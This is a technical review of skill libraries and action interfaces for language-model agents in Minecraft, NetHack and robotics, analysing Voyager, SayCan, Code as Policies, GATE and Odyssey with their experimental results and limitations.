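# Skill libraries and high-level actions for language-model agents in simulated worlds

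## Actions, skills and simulated worlds

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses what to do next in an environment such as a website, a code repository or, in the cases that follow, a game or simulator. The model can only read text (and sometimes images) and write text. The software around it, called the harness, turns the state of the game into an observation the model can read, passes the model's answer back to the game as an action, and then repeats the cycle with a new observation. The harness usually also keeps a record of what has happened so far. A decision is one call to the model that selects what to do next.

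The action interface is the set of actions the model can choose from, with their descriptions. It can offer primitive actions, which are the smallest the agent can request, such as a key press or a step onto the next square. It can also offer skills, which are named procedures or learned policies that each carry out several primitive actions when the model calls them once. An interface that offers both is a mixed interface. A skill library is a stored collection of skills with descriptions that an agent uses to find them. The design of the interface determines how often the model must make a decision and how precisely it can control the agent. It also affects who deserves credit for a good result, since whoever wrote or trained the skills deserves part of the credit when the agent uses them.

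### Chopping a tree, three ways

Minecraft is a game set in a three-dimensional world of blocks. The player starts with nothing and needs wood to begin making almost any tool. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained a neural network to play it as people do, through the screen, keyboard and mouse, at 20 actions a second. At that rate, collecting one log requires 60 consecutive "attack" actions, or three seconds of holding down the mouse button, even if the player is already facing the tree. An untrained agent that chose "attack" at random half the time would choose it 60 times in a row with probability (1/2)^60, less than one in a billion billion. A proficient human needs about 970 actions to make a crafting table and about 24,000, or about 20 minutes of play, to make diamond tools.

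The same task looks different to a programmer. Mineflayer is an open-source JavaScript library for writing Minecraft bots. A short program asks it for the position of a nearby log, has a pathfinder walk there, puts an axe in the character's hand, calls a digging function and walks over the dropped item. With the plug-in *mineflayer-collectblock* the program shrinks to two lines:

```js
const log = bot.findBlock({ matching: logId, maxDistance: 64 })
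await bot.collectBlock.collect(log)
```

Chopping a tree becomes a skill once those two lines have a name and a one-sentence description. The model writes one short command and makes its next decision when the log is in the inventory or the attempt has failed. In *Collaborating Action by Action*, White, Nottingham and colleagues (2025) built 47 such commands into their Minecraft platform, MINDcraft. One of them hands items to another player, so a single call replaces code that finds the player, walks over, looks up the logs in the inventory and drops four of them.

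Which actions count as primitive depends on the interface. The smallest action for the network that Baker and colleagues trained is a twentieth of a second of mouse and keyboard input. For an agent that writes Mineflayer code, it is a call such as "dig this block", and the agent cannot control the dozens of individual game ticks within that call.

### Options

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, had a formal account of such extended actions long before language models could use them. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, start from a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent perceives a state $s$ and picks a primitive action $a$; the environment returns a reward and a new state, whose probability depends only on $s$ and $a$. To this they add the option, a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$:

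- $I$, the initiation set, contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- $\pi$, the internal policy, gives the probability $\pi(s,a)$ of each primitive action while the option runs.
- $\beta$, the termination function, gives the probability $\beta(s)$ that the option stops on reaching state $s$.

In their example of opening a door, the initiation set contains the states in which a door is present, the policy reaches for, grasps and turns the knob, and the termination function detects that the door is open. For the tree, $I$ would contain the states with a tree within reach, $\pi$ would select "attack", and $\beta$ would equal 1 once the log drops.

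A primitive action fits the same definition because it is an option that always stops after one step. A mixed interface therefore needs no separate theory, since the agent is choosing among options of different lengths. Options can also select other options, which gives composite skills (skills that call other skills). A rule such as "give up after 100 steps" depends on how long the option has been running, which the current state does not show, so Sutton and colleagues also allow options whose policy and termination can depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

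A higher-level policy picks an option, waits until it terminates and then picks again. This is called call-and-return control. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) apply it to language agents in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*. The model is the higher-level policy, and the options are Python procedures for the dungeon game NetHack. Because much of NetHack's state is hidden from the player, they define an option's three components over the history of the game so far. Their initiation set allows any skill to start at any time, so the model must judge whether a call makes sense. A skill stops when its task is done or when something unexpected happens, such as the character losing health.

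### Fewer decisions, and what they cost

If an episode takes $N$ primitive actions and each decision triggers $k$ of them on average, the model makes about $N/k$ decisions. The figures below use the 24,000 actions that lead to diamond tools and assume two seconds per model call.

| Primitive actions per decision (k) | Decisions | Time spent on model calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,000 | 13 hours 20 minutes |
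| 10 | 2,400 | 80 minutes |
| 60 | 400 | about 13 minutes |

Because $k$ is an average over decisions, single key presses lower it quickly. An agent that alternates between a 60-action skill and a one-step action has $k = 30.5$ and needs about 787 decisions, nearly twice as many as with the skill alone. Fewer decisions also mean fewer chances for error. If one decision in a thousand ruined the run, an agent would get through 400 decisions about two times in three and would almost never get through 24,000. This comparison overstates the benefit of skills because it assumes that they never fail.

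In practice the saving can be smaller than in such round-number examples. Cupiał and colleagues found that skills cut the number of model calls per episode by an average factor of 5.1 across 14 models playing NetHack. An agent with skills also gets into different situations from one without them, which changes $N$, so this factor is not a clean measurement of $k$.

The drawback of a skill is that the model cannot intervene while it runs. Sutton and colleagues measured this effect in a small navigation task. An agent had to cross a plane in steps of 0.01, using seven controllers that each steered straight to a landmark. Running each controller to its end took 600 steps, against 425 for the best path in primitive actions. They then let the agent compare, at every step, the value of continuing with the current controller and the value of choosing again, and switch if choosing again was worth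 more. This let the agent cut corners and reduced the path to 474 steps. They also proved that, given correct values, switching by this rule never lowers the expected return.

The comparison takes almost no computation with a table of values, but a language model would need another call at each step, which the skill was meant to avoid. A rule such as "stop when health drops" can replace those calls with a check in ordinary code, though it covers only the situations its author thought of.

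Sutton and colleagues also tested what happens when a set of skills has gaps. They gave an agent in a grid of four rooms options that led only to the hallways between rooms. When the goal was in a hallway, planning with these options alone found an optimal route after two rounds of calculation. When the goal was in the middle of a room, hallway options alone could not solve the task. Adding the four one-cell moves fixed this. The calculation then spread cell by cell around the goal until it reached a hallway, and room by room from there. This is the basic case for an interface that mixes skills with low-level actions. Adding more options can still hurt, and Sutton and colleagues cite earlier work on fixed action sequences in which too many slowed planning.

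### The worlds

Most of the Minecraft work builds on one of two base layers. MineRL began as a collection of human play. Guss, Houghton and colleagues released more than 60 million pairs of game state and recorded action in *MineRL* (2019). According to *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019), the records store the picture on the player's screen, key presses and mouse movements twenty times a second, plus facts about the game such as the inventory. They also contain some combined actions, such as crafting an item in a single step, so even this low level had a few small skills built in. Baker and colleagues did not use these combined actions, so their network had to drag items into the right slots of the crafting menu with the mouse.

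The other layer is PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer*. Its documentation lists functions for movement, fighting, crafting and inventory, a search that finds any block in milliseconds, and an add-on that plans walking routes with A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. An agent on this layer works from privileged state, which is information read out of the simulator that a human player would have to see or work out, so it doesn't need to look around for a tree or recognise one in the picture. Voyager, an agent that writes its own skills, and MINDcraft both run on Mineflayer. A diamond pickaxe made through Mineflayer is evidence of quite different abilities from one made with mouse and keyboard, even though the two are the same object in the game.

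NetHack is older and draws its dungeon in text characters. The player must descend through more than 50 levels, fetch the Amulet of Yendor and carry it back to the surface. The program generates new levels for every game. A successful game takes tens to hundreds of thousands of turns, and a single mistake can end it. The primitive actions are commands such as moving one square, kicking or searching the surroundings. The game waits between turns, so a slow model adds time and cost but does not put the character in danger.

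The Pokémon games are role-playing games for handheld consoles. The player walks through towns, caves and fields, catches creatures and fights turn-based battles with them, using a direction pad and a few buttons. Agents usually play in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. The harness may show the model only the screen or add information from the console's memory. Other simulated worlds are households. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code from images and text, names VirtualHome as an early example. This 2018 simulator represents household activities as programs.

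### Kitchen robots first

The idea of a language model that calls skills took shape in robotics. A model that has never seen the kitchen gives poor orders. Asked to help with a spilled drink, it may propose a vacuum cleaner, although the room has none and the robot could not use one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, met this problem with a system called SayCan. They gave a one-armed mobile robot a list of trained skills with short labels, such as "find a sponge", and had the model score these labels instead of writing freely. For an instruction $i$, a state $s$ and a skill with label $\ell$, the score is

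$$p(\ell \mid i) \times p(c \mid s, \ell).$$

The first factor is the probability that the language model assigns to the skill's label as the next step. The second is the estimated probability that the skill will complete from the present state. This estimate comes from reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected reward equals the probability of success. The robot runs the skill with the highest product, the harness adds its label to the plan, and the scoring repeats until "done" has the highest product.

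In an invented example, the model gives "pick up the sponge" a score of 0.6 and "find a sponge" a score of 0.3. No sponge is in view, so their chances of success are 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each score by the chance of success gives 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge.

Ahn and colleagues tried 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged 84% of the plans correct, and the robot carried out 74% of the instructions. Without the success estimate, correct plans fell to 67%. The drop was steepest, from 64% to 18%, on instructions that depended on what the robot was already doing or holding, though there were only 11 of these. In a real kitchen, 81% of the plans were correct, but the robot carried out only 60% of the instructions. On 21 requests involving newly added drawer skills, every plan was correct but the robot completed only a third, so the failures came from executing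 the skills rather than choosing them.

SayCan used its success estimates only when choosing a skill. If a skill failed midway, SayCan still added the skill's label to the plan and did not report the failure to the language model. It was also limited to a fixed list of skills. It could follow the instruction "Move the coke can a bit to the right" only if someone had trained a skill for moving things a bit to the right.

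In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had the model write the control program, so it no longer needed a ready-made skill for every step. For the can, the model wrote a few lines of Python that move the gripper until it holds the can, read its position, shift it by 0.1 and let go. The program can observe the world between movements, so a loop such as "move right until the detector reports an apple" can react on every pass without calling the model again. This restores some of the control lost with call-and-return, provided the model wrote the right condition into the loop.

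When generated code called a function that did not exist, their harness prompted the model to write it, then checked the new function for missing functions in turn. Later programs could reuse these functions, which makes this an early form of a library that an agent writes for itself. Before running any code, the harness rejected programs that contained import statements, certain special variable names or calls that execute further code. These checks protect the computer but do not examine what the arm is about to do.

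*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) credits Code as Policies with giving clear form to the use of programs as the interface between model and environment. *Beyond NL2Code* identifies the main difficulty as the mismatch between discrete code and the continuous, noisy movement of the physical world. Games remove much of this difficulty. Minecraft blocks, for example, have whole-number coordinates, and there is no robot gripper to calibrate. This is probably one reason skill libraries for language models developed so quickly in games.

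### What "skill" can mean

In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, Li (2026) found at least six meanings of the word "skill". Three of them matter for agents in simulated worlds.

An executable procedure is code, such as the two-line log collector or the Python procedures for NetHack. People can read it, test it and correct a single line.

A learned policy, such as one of SayCan's robot skills, is a trained network that turns observations into actions. It has no readable steps, so learning what it does requires running it. A list of such skills can also be produced without people. Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, cut Minecraft recordings into segments without action labels, then searched for recurring sequences, such as collecting wood and then making a workbench. Their method finds the list of skills and its hierarchy,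 but an agent still needs policies that can perform those skills.

A text skill is written advice, stored for reuse, that the model reads before choosing its own actions. It is not executable. Many current systems keep such advice in instruction files named SKILL.md, though the distinction between text skills and executable ones is less clear when a file comes with code. Cupiał and colleagues say their skills differ from instruction files because the skills act in the game itself. In the count of decisions, a text skill can lower $N$ if its advice helps the agent avoid some mistakes, but it doesn't change $k$, and it gives the model more to read at every decision.

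## Voyager: an agent that writes its own skills

Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is a Minecraft agent that writes programs and keeps the ones that work. It begins with an empty skill library and one broad aim, to discover as many different things as possible. OpenAI's GPT-4 chooses the tasks, writes JavaScript to carry them out and judges the results. The cheaper GPT-3.5 does side jobs such as describing finished programs. Neither model's weights change during play, so everything the agent learns is in the stored programs and two lists of completed and failed tasks.

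Much of the later work on skill libraries builds on Voyager. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) traces the skill libraries of today's robot agents to it. *EvoSkill* (2026) describes it as one of the origins of the SKILL.md files that coding agents load, although people still write most of those files by hand. Voyager's original experiments used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models.

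### One skill, from task to library

A stone shovel is a good example of Voyager's loop, because Wang and colleagues print part of its program and the errors that came before it. The loop starts with GPT-4 proposing the next task. Its prompt describes the character's situation and lists the tasks completed and failed so far. At first the description covers only basic items, equipment, position and nearby blocks. It includes health, hunger and the time of day only after 15 completed tasks. From then on, the prompt also contains questions about the game that GPT-3.5 asks and answers, such as which ores occur in a sparse jungle.

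GPT-4 must reply with a single short task, such as "Craft 1 stone shovel". It may not propose building, placing, planting or trading, because the checker cannot see the screen and success at these tasks is hard to confirm without it. This restricts the kinds of skill that can enter the library.

Voyager uses a second prompt to have GPT-4 write the program. The prompt contains the task, a set of supplied functions, up to five skills from the library and, after a failed attempt, the previous program with its errors. GPT-4 first explains any earlier failure, then makes a plan, then writes a function. The function has to be reusable, so it must check the inventory instead of assuming that the ingredients are there. It may not use infinite loops or recursion.

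In the shovel example, the game returned two messages saying that the character needed two more sticks to make a shovel and two more planks to make sticks. GPT-4's revised program works backwards from the shovel. If there are too few sticks, it counts the planks, and if there are too few planks, it cuts an acacia log and turns it into planks. Then it makes the sticks and the shovel. The messages were this precise because Wang and colleagues had written such messages into the supplied functions. Other errors come from the JavaScript interpreter. When GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", the interpreter reported that no such item existed, and GPT-4 changed it to a wooden axe.

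After each run, a separate GPT-4 call decides whether the task has succeeded. It receives the task and the character's state at the end of the run, but not the program or a record of what happened while it ran. It returns its reasoning, a true-or-false verdict and, after a failure, advice for the next attempt. The missing information hardly matters when the task is to obtain a shovel, which is either in the inventory or not. For other tasks, GPT-4 has to infer success from indirect evidence. One example in its prompt treats rotten flesh in the inventory as proof that the character killed a zombie, but flesh left over from an earlier fight would look the same.

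GPT-4 gets four attempts at a task. If all four fail, Voyager adds the task to a list of failures and the curriculum proposes another, though it may return to the failed task later. If an attempt succeeds, GPT-3.5 describes the program in at most six sentences. Another model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the embeddings of texts with similar meanings. Voyager stores the program in the library with this embedding as its key.

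A single success is enough for admission, and it doesn't guarantee that the program works in other situations. One of the five complete skills that Wang and colleagues print makes wooden planks. In shortened form it reads:

```js
const log = logNames.find(name => has(bot, name))
if (!log) await mineWoodLog(bot)
const plank = plankNames[logNames.indexOf(log)]
await craftItem(bot, plank, 1)
```

This works if the character already has a log. If it has none, the second line fetches one, but `log` stays empty. The third line then finds no matching plank, and the crafting call fails. Calling the skill again would succeed, because by then there is a log in the inventory. The skill probably passed its check because the character happened to be carrying wood.

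Some later systems check skills more strictly before storing them. In ASPIRE, a 2026 robot system described in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a fresh verifier agent must reproduce a repair's success before the repair enters the shared library. But the verifier repeats the original task, so it would catch a lucky success more reliably than a hidden assumption like the one about the log.

### What the supplied functions already do

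Wang and colleagues call their supplied functions "control primitives". Compared with a key press, each of them does a lot of work.

| Function | What one call does |
|---|---|
| `exploreUntil` | Walks in a given direction until a condition holds or time runs out |
| `mineBlock` | Finds blocks of a given type within 32 blocks, walks to them, digs them out and collects them |
| `craftItem` | Finds a crafting table, walks to it, looks up the recipe and crafts the item |
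| `placeItem` | Finds a neighbouring block to attach the item to, walks there and places it |
| `smeltItem` | Walks to a furnace, adds fuel and material, waits 12 seconds per item and takes out the product |
| `killMob` | Finds the nearest creature of a given kind, attacks it and collects what it drops |
| `getItemFromChest`, `depositItemIntoChest` | Walk to a chest at any distance and move items out of it or into it |

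Another function looks inside a chest. GPT-4 can also call some of Mineflayer's own functions for planning routes, holding and using items, eating, fishing and sleeping. But the prompt forbids Mineflayer's lower-level calls for digging, crafting and attacking, so `mineBlock`, `craftItem` and `killMob` are the primitive actions for these activities.

If there is a tree nearby, the agent can make a crafting table in three calls (mine a log, craft planks, craft the table), while a proficient human needs about 970 key and mouse actions. The agent needs the right ingredients but doesn't have to know the recipe. The search functions can also locate ore inside solid rock. Wang and colleagues limit the search to 32 blocks and add "Do not cheat" to the instruction.

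The setup also limits what the agent can lose. A character that dies keeps its inventory when it returns to life, and the agent gets its crafting table and furnace back after each program. Wang and colleagues did not compare Voyager directly with agents that play from the screen, because Voyager controls the character through Mineflayer's high-level functions. GPT-4 mainly works out the order of the steps, the quantities and how to handle missing ingredients.

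It also has to get all of this right in advance, because under call-and-return control it sees no results until the program ends. The most it can do is write a stopping condition into a call to `exploreUntil`.

### Finding a skill again

When a new task arrives, GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for solving it. Voyager combines the suggestion with the latest feedback from the game, embeds the result, retrieves the five skills whose descriptions are closest and adds their code to the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested the retrieval on 309 samples. The relevant skill ranked first in 80.2% of samples and in the top five in 96.5%.

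A retrieved skill can help in two ways. The new program can call it, producing a composite skill, as when the plank program calls a skill that mines a log, or a program for smelting iron calls one that makes a furnace. GPT-4 can also use the old code as an example and write something similar, in which case the skill helps in much the same way as written advice. The retrieval test shows that the right code usually reaches the prompt, but not what GPT-4 does with it.

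The required format makes skills less useful to call, because every function takes the bot as its only argument and the caller cannot specify a quantity or a material. The printed examples include skills for smelting five pieces of raw iron, mining ten blocks of cobbled deepslate and catching five fish. An agent that needs eight iron ingots must call the smelting skill twice or write a new program. This works against the instruction to write generic code and encourages near-duplicate skills. *GATE* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) criticises Voyager for having no mechanism to remove near-duplicates.

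### Sixty-three items

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times for 160 iterations each. An iteration is one round of writing and running a program. It involves more than one model call, since the checker's verdict and each new task also require calls. The three runs collected 63, 58 and 67 different kinds of item, an average of 63. These include diamonds and iron armour but also dirt and gravel, and each kind of wood counts separately, so the total measures variety more than difficulty.

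Wang and colleagues adapted three general methods for language-model agents to compare with Voyager. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, Reflexion adds written reflections on past failures, and AutoGPT splits a large goal into smaller ones. All three were told to explore the world and get as many items as possible. AutoGPT collected 11, 22 and 25 items across its runs, Reflexion five in every run, and ReAct at most four. Wang and colleagues report that Voyager collected 3.3 times as many items as AutoGPT. In the journal version of the paper, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) give the ratio as 3.1.

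This comparison tests whole systems. The other methods had neither a library nor a curriculum of manageable next steps, and the instruction "get as many items as possible" is hard to turn into a program.

A second measure was how many iterations each agent took to make its first wooden, stone, iron and diamond tools. The numbers below are averages over the runs in which the agent made that tool.

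| Method | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 ± 2 | 11 ± 2 | 21 ± 7 | 102 (1 run of 3) |
| Voyager without its library | 7 ± 2 | 9 ± 4 | 29 ± 11 | never |
| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 | 94 ± 72 | 135 ± 103 | never |
| ReAct, Reflexion | never | never | never | never |

The abstract's claim that Voyager reaches milestones up to 15.3 times faster comes from the table's first column, 92 divided by 6. The claim deserves some caution because the table shows AutoGPT making wooden, stone and iron tools in all three runs, but the published item list for its first run contains no tools. The AutoGPT row may come from longer or separate runs.

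"Discovery" also needs a qualification, because GPT-4's training data included text about Minecraft. *Lomekwi* (2026) gives the example of rotten flesh. A new player has to kill a zombie to learn that it drops rotten flesh, whereas GPT-4 starts with that information. Wang and colleagues openly rely on this prior knowledge, and describe a Minecraft wiki as optional because GPT-3.5 already has good knowledge of the game. Voyager's results are therefore better evidence that an agent can turn knowledge into working programs than that it can learn how an unfamiliar world works.

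### How much does the library help?

The first two rows of the table differ only in whether Voyager had the library, and their results are close. With the library, Voyager made wooden tools one iteration sooner and stone tools two iterations later. It made iron tools eight iterations sooner, but with three runs on each side and spreads of 7 and 11, that could easily be chance. Only one of the six runs produced a diamond tool, a sword, and that run had the library. This could easily be chance too, because a single success would be in a run with the library half the time even if the library made no difference.

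A weak effect in the first 20 iterations is unsurprising, because the library starts empty and the supplied functions already cover mining and crafting, so there is little to reuse. Wang and colleagues report that without the library, the number of items levelled off later in the run, when reuse should matter more.

The library had a better chance to help in the other Voyager experiment. The researchers placed the agent in a new world with an empty inventory, let it keep the library it had built in earlier play, and gave it four tasks it had not done before. GPT-4 broke each task into subgoals. Every method had three attempts per task and 50 iterations per attempt.

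| Method | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 19 ± 3 | 18 ± 7 | 21 ± 5 | 18 ± 2 |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2 of 3) | 30 ± 9 | 27 ± 9 | 26 ± 3 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) | never | 30 (2 of 3) |
| AutoGPT | never | never | never | never |

Here the library reduced the number of iterations on every task, by about 36% overall. It changed the success rate much less, with Voyager succeeding in 12 out of 12 attempts with the library and 11 out of 12 without it. GPT-4, the supplied functions, the error messages and the checker were already enough for these tasks, and the library made them quicker. It saved an average of about 11 iterations per task, so a library that took 160 iterations to build would have saved that many after roughly 15 tasks of this kind.

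With Voyager's library, AutoGPT's successes rose from zero to four in 12 attempts. This is the paper's best evidence that the stored programs have some value in themselves, since an agent that had not written them could use them. The tasks were new but fairly close to what the library covered. A compass, for instance, needs iron ingots and redstone, which Voyager had encountered while working on other tasks.

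Luo and colleagues ran a similar comparison on GATE, their successor to Voyager, which merges overlapping skills and links each skill to those it calls. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. GATE made diamond tools in all three runs with or without its library, but took 29 iterations with the library and 125 without. On the lava-bucket task, it succeeded in all three runs with the library and in none without it. These gaps are much larger than Voyager's. However, the iteration counts include only program runs, not the model calls GATE also makes to check new skills.

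Research outside games gives a reason to check whether agents reuse their stored skills, as well as how well they score. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined LEGO-Prover and TroVE, two systems that build libraries for mathematics. Both had reported higher accuracy, yet they almost never reused a stored function. Further tests suggested that most of the gain came from correcting mistakes and from comparing several answers to the same problem. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) returned to LEGO-Prover and found no improvement in accuracy. Voyager is somewhat different, because several of its printed skills do call other skills. But Wang and colleagues don't report how often this happens, so it is unknown how much of the saving comes from direct reuse.

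### The curriculum and the checker

Other parts of Voyager affected the item count more than the library did when Wang and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time.

| Change | Effect on the number of different items |
|---|---|
| Random tasks instead of GPT-4's curriculum | 93% fewer |
| GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 for writing code | about 82% fewer |
| No self-verification | 73% fewer |
| No skill library | levels off later in the run |

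The random curriculum drew its tasks from 101 items that Voyager had obtained in earlier play. It could assign a diamond sword before the character had any wood, and the agent would then waste four attempts. The 93% drop shows that the order of tasks matters a great deal, but not that GPT-4 has to choose it. A fairer comparison would use the same 101 items sorted by difficulty. Wang and colleagues also tried a handwritten list, which did worse than GPT-4's curriculum too, but it had only ten steps leading to a diamond and was unlikely to produce a wide variety of items.

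The result for self-verification also has more than one cause. Without a verdict, the agent cannot tell when a task is finished, so in this version GPT-4 wrote and revised every program for the full four rounds. That limited the agent to 40 tasks in 160 iterations, and part of the loss came from rewriting programs that already worked. The experiment also compares GPT-4's verdicts only with having no verdicts. For a task like "Craft 1 stone shovel", a line of ordinary code that checks the inventory would verify success. A language model is more useful when nobody has written such a test, as when an agent invents its own tasks.

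### Where it goes wrong

GPT-4's knowledge of Minecraft was extensive but unreliable. The curriculum sometimes included tasks that required a copper sword or chestplate, neither of which existed in the game. When writing code, GPT-4 tended to use cobblestone, which doesn't burn, as furnace fuel, and it sometimes called functions it had not been given. These mistakes were relatively harmless, because a call to a missing function produced an error message and an impossible task went on the list of failures after four attempts.

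Wrong verdicts are more troublesome. Wang and colleagues report that the checker sometimes failed to recognise spider string as evidence that the character had beaten a spider. Rejecting a program that works wastes attempts and can keep it out of the library. Accepting one that doesn't work does more lasting damage, because the faulty program enters the library, the curriculum treats the task as done, and later programs may call the faulty skill. The published algorithm has no step for removing skills.

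In *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) measured how often this second kind of error occurs in a harder setting. They gave Voyager screenshots and had it build simple structures, which the original curriculum avoided. The checker reported 20 successes in 50 attempts, and Smyth and Suglia confirmed 18 of them by inspecting the results themselves. Both false successes were pyramids, whose shape is harder to judge from a single picture than that of a pole. Smyth and Suglia also found that the agent did worse because it got no feedback until it had finished a whole structure.

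### Reruns with other models

Wang and colleagues repeated their exploration experiment with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and got roughly the same result. Other researchers have since tested Voyager with different models, again with three runs each. *MindForge* (2024) tested it with three open-weight models.

| Source | Model | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4 | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (1 of 3) |
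| Smyth and Suglia | GPT-4o | 11 | 19 | 25 (2 of 3) | not tested |
| Luo and colleagues | GPT-4o | 7 | 12 | 48 | 126 (2 of 3) |
| *MindForge* | Llama 3.1-70B | 19 | never | never | not reported |
| *MindForge* | Llama 3.1-8B, Mixtral 8×7B | never | never | never | not reported |

The newer GPT-4o did not speed up Voyager's progress to iron. Smyth and Suglia suspect this is because Wang and colleagues wrote the prompts for GPT-4. The two GPT-4o reruns seem to give conflicting results for iron, but Smyth and Suglia stopped after 30 iterations. A run that would have reached iron at iteration 50 counts as a failure and is left out of their average, which makes Voyager look faster.

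In Luo and colleagues' rerun, Voyager also found fewer items than in the original, with 50, 45 and 37 in the three runs. On the four tasks in a new world, it succeeded in 10 of 12 attempts. It made the compass in 18 iterations, as in the original, but needed 46 for the golden sword instead of 18. The rerun reproduced the broad pattern, but individual numbers can differ by a factor of two or more.

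Guo, Gong and colleagues (May 2026), in *PEAM*, tested several agents on a larger set of tasks. Each agent attempted each of 11 long Minecraft tasks three times, using GPT-4o and the same Mineflayer interface. Voyager completed 18 of its 33 trials, compared with 9 for Reflexion and 2 for ReAct without any memory. The methods differ in more than their memory, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the skill library.

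Guo and colleagues' own agent, PEAM, completed 23 tasks. It uses successful programs to train small add-on modules for an 8-billion-parameter model, which can then write the code without first reading old skills. PEAM used 4,600 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task, compared with Voyager's 31,200. Much of Voyager's token use comes from sending a prompt with retrieved skills, instructions and feedback at each attempt.

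None of these reruns of Voyager uses a model released after 2024, so they are weak evidence of how the same loop would perform with the much stronger coding models of 2026. They are more informative about weak models. Llama 3.1-70B made wooden tools in all three runs but got no further, and the two smaller models did not manage even that. An agent that has to write its own skills needs a model good enough to write the first few, because until then it has nothing in its library to build on.

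## Odyssey and MINDcraft: skills written by people

If people write the skills in advance, the model only has to choose among them, so a much smaller model than Voyager needs may be enough. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) tried this in Minecraft in *ODYSSEY*. They built on Voyager's code, replaced its self-written skills with a fixed library, and ran most of their experiments on 8-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-3, an open-weight model from Meta. Part of their motive was to save money, as they estimated that running Voyager with GPT-4 would cost thousands of dollars per experiment.

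### Odyssey's library

The lower layer of the library contains 40 functions built on Mineflayer. Liu and colleagues call them "primitive skills", although one finds and kills several monsters in a single call. Eighteen come from Voyager. Another 14 add tasks such as planting seeds, feeding animals and putting on the best available armour. The remaining eight work with coordinates, such as checking which block is above a given position, because an agent that receives only text cannot see its surroundings.

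The upper layer contains 183 composite skills, such as `mineDiamond`, `craftIronPickaxe` and `shearSheep`. A composite skill first checks whether the character has what the job requires. If something is missing, it calls the skill that provides it, and that skill checks its own requirements in the same way. This is called recursive prerequisite resolution. For example, if the character has no iron pickaxe, `mineDiamond` calls `craftIronPickaxe`, which calls further skills. Mining a diamond involves 13 skills in total.

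The language model has three roles. As planner, it proposes subgoals such as "craft iron pickaxe". As in Voyager, the harness then finds candidate skills by comparing the subgoal with the skills' descriptions (it retrieves five according to the paper's main text, ten according to its appendix). As actor, the model picks one of these skills by replying with the program's name, and it writes no code.

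The model acts as critic and judges whether the skill worked. It receives the inventory from before and after the run, whereas Voyager's checker receives only the final state. The prompt partly undoes this advantage by telling the critic to accept a mining task if the item is in the inventory or its count has increased, so an agent that already holds a log could pass "mine 1 wood log" without mining one.

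### An iron pickaxe from nothing

Every pickaxe takes three units of its material and two sticks, according to the player-written guide on Fandom. Mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, and mining stone requires a wooden one, so the agent has to make three pickaxes. It also needs a crafting table (four planks) and a furnace (eight cobblestones).

Three logs give 12 planks. The table takes four, two batches of sticks take another four, and the wooden pickaxe takes three, which leaves one plank and two spare sticks. The furnace also needs fuel. According to the Minecraft Wiki, a log or plank smelts 1.5 items and a stick smelts half an item. The leftovers would smelt only 2.5 of the three pieces of iron, so the agent needs a fourth log unless it finds coal.

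Suppose the model has separate skills for mining, crafting, smelting and placing, and that each of them fails if anything is missing. If the agent stays near its table and makes no mistakes, it needs 13 decisions.

| | Decision | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mine 4 logs | Bare hands |
| 2 | Craft 12 planks | 3 logs |
| 3 | Craft a crafting table | 4 planks |
| 4 | Place the table | |
| 5 | Craft 8 sticks | 4 planks |
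| 6 | Craft a wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks |
| 7 | Mine 11 cobblestones | Wooden pickaxe |
| 8 | Craft a stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestones, 2 sticks |
| 9 | Craft a furnace | 8 cobblestones |
| 10 | Place the furnace | |
| 11 | Mine 3 raw iron | Stone pickaxe |
| 12 | Smelt 3 iron ingots | 3 raw iron, 1 log and 1 plank as fuel |
| 13 | Craft an iron pickaxe | 3 ingots, 2 sticks |

If the model got each decision right 95% of the time and could not recover from a mistake, it would finish the pickaxe in about half of its attempts.

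`craftIronPickaxe` reduces the 13 decisions to one. The program works backwards from the pickaxe to the ingots, the raw iron and the stone pickaxe needed to mine it, until it reaches something the character can collect by hand. The model no longer has to specify the quantities, or even that iron needs a furnace.

The agent still has to decide whether an iron pickaxe is worth the time. Liu and colleagues' combat tasks depend on such choices. In one example, the agent had to defeat a skeleton and could improve its plan after each fight. It first planned an iron sword and a full set of iron armour, spent about 13 minutes gathering and crafting, and won with 14 of its 20 health points left. For the second fight it planned only an iron sword, which took three minutes. For the third it made a wooden sword in 21 seconds and still won with nine points left.

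### Odyssey's results

Liu and colleagues first tested the library on five standard goals, with 120 runs each. The agent always succeeded within 15 minutes, taking 4.4 minutes on average to make an iron tool and 6.5 minutes to obtain a diamond. These results reflect the library more than the model, because the test script in the published code, zju-vipa's *Odyssey*, supplies subgoals such as "craft iron pickaxe" and "mine diamond". The model does little more than pick the skill with almost the same name.

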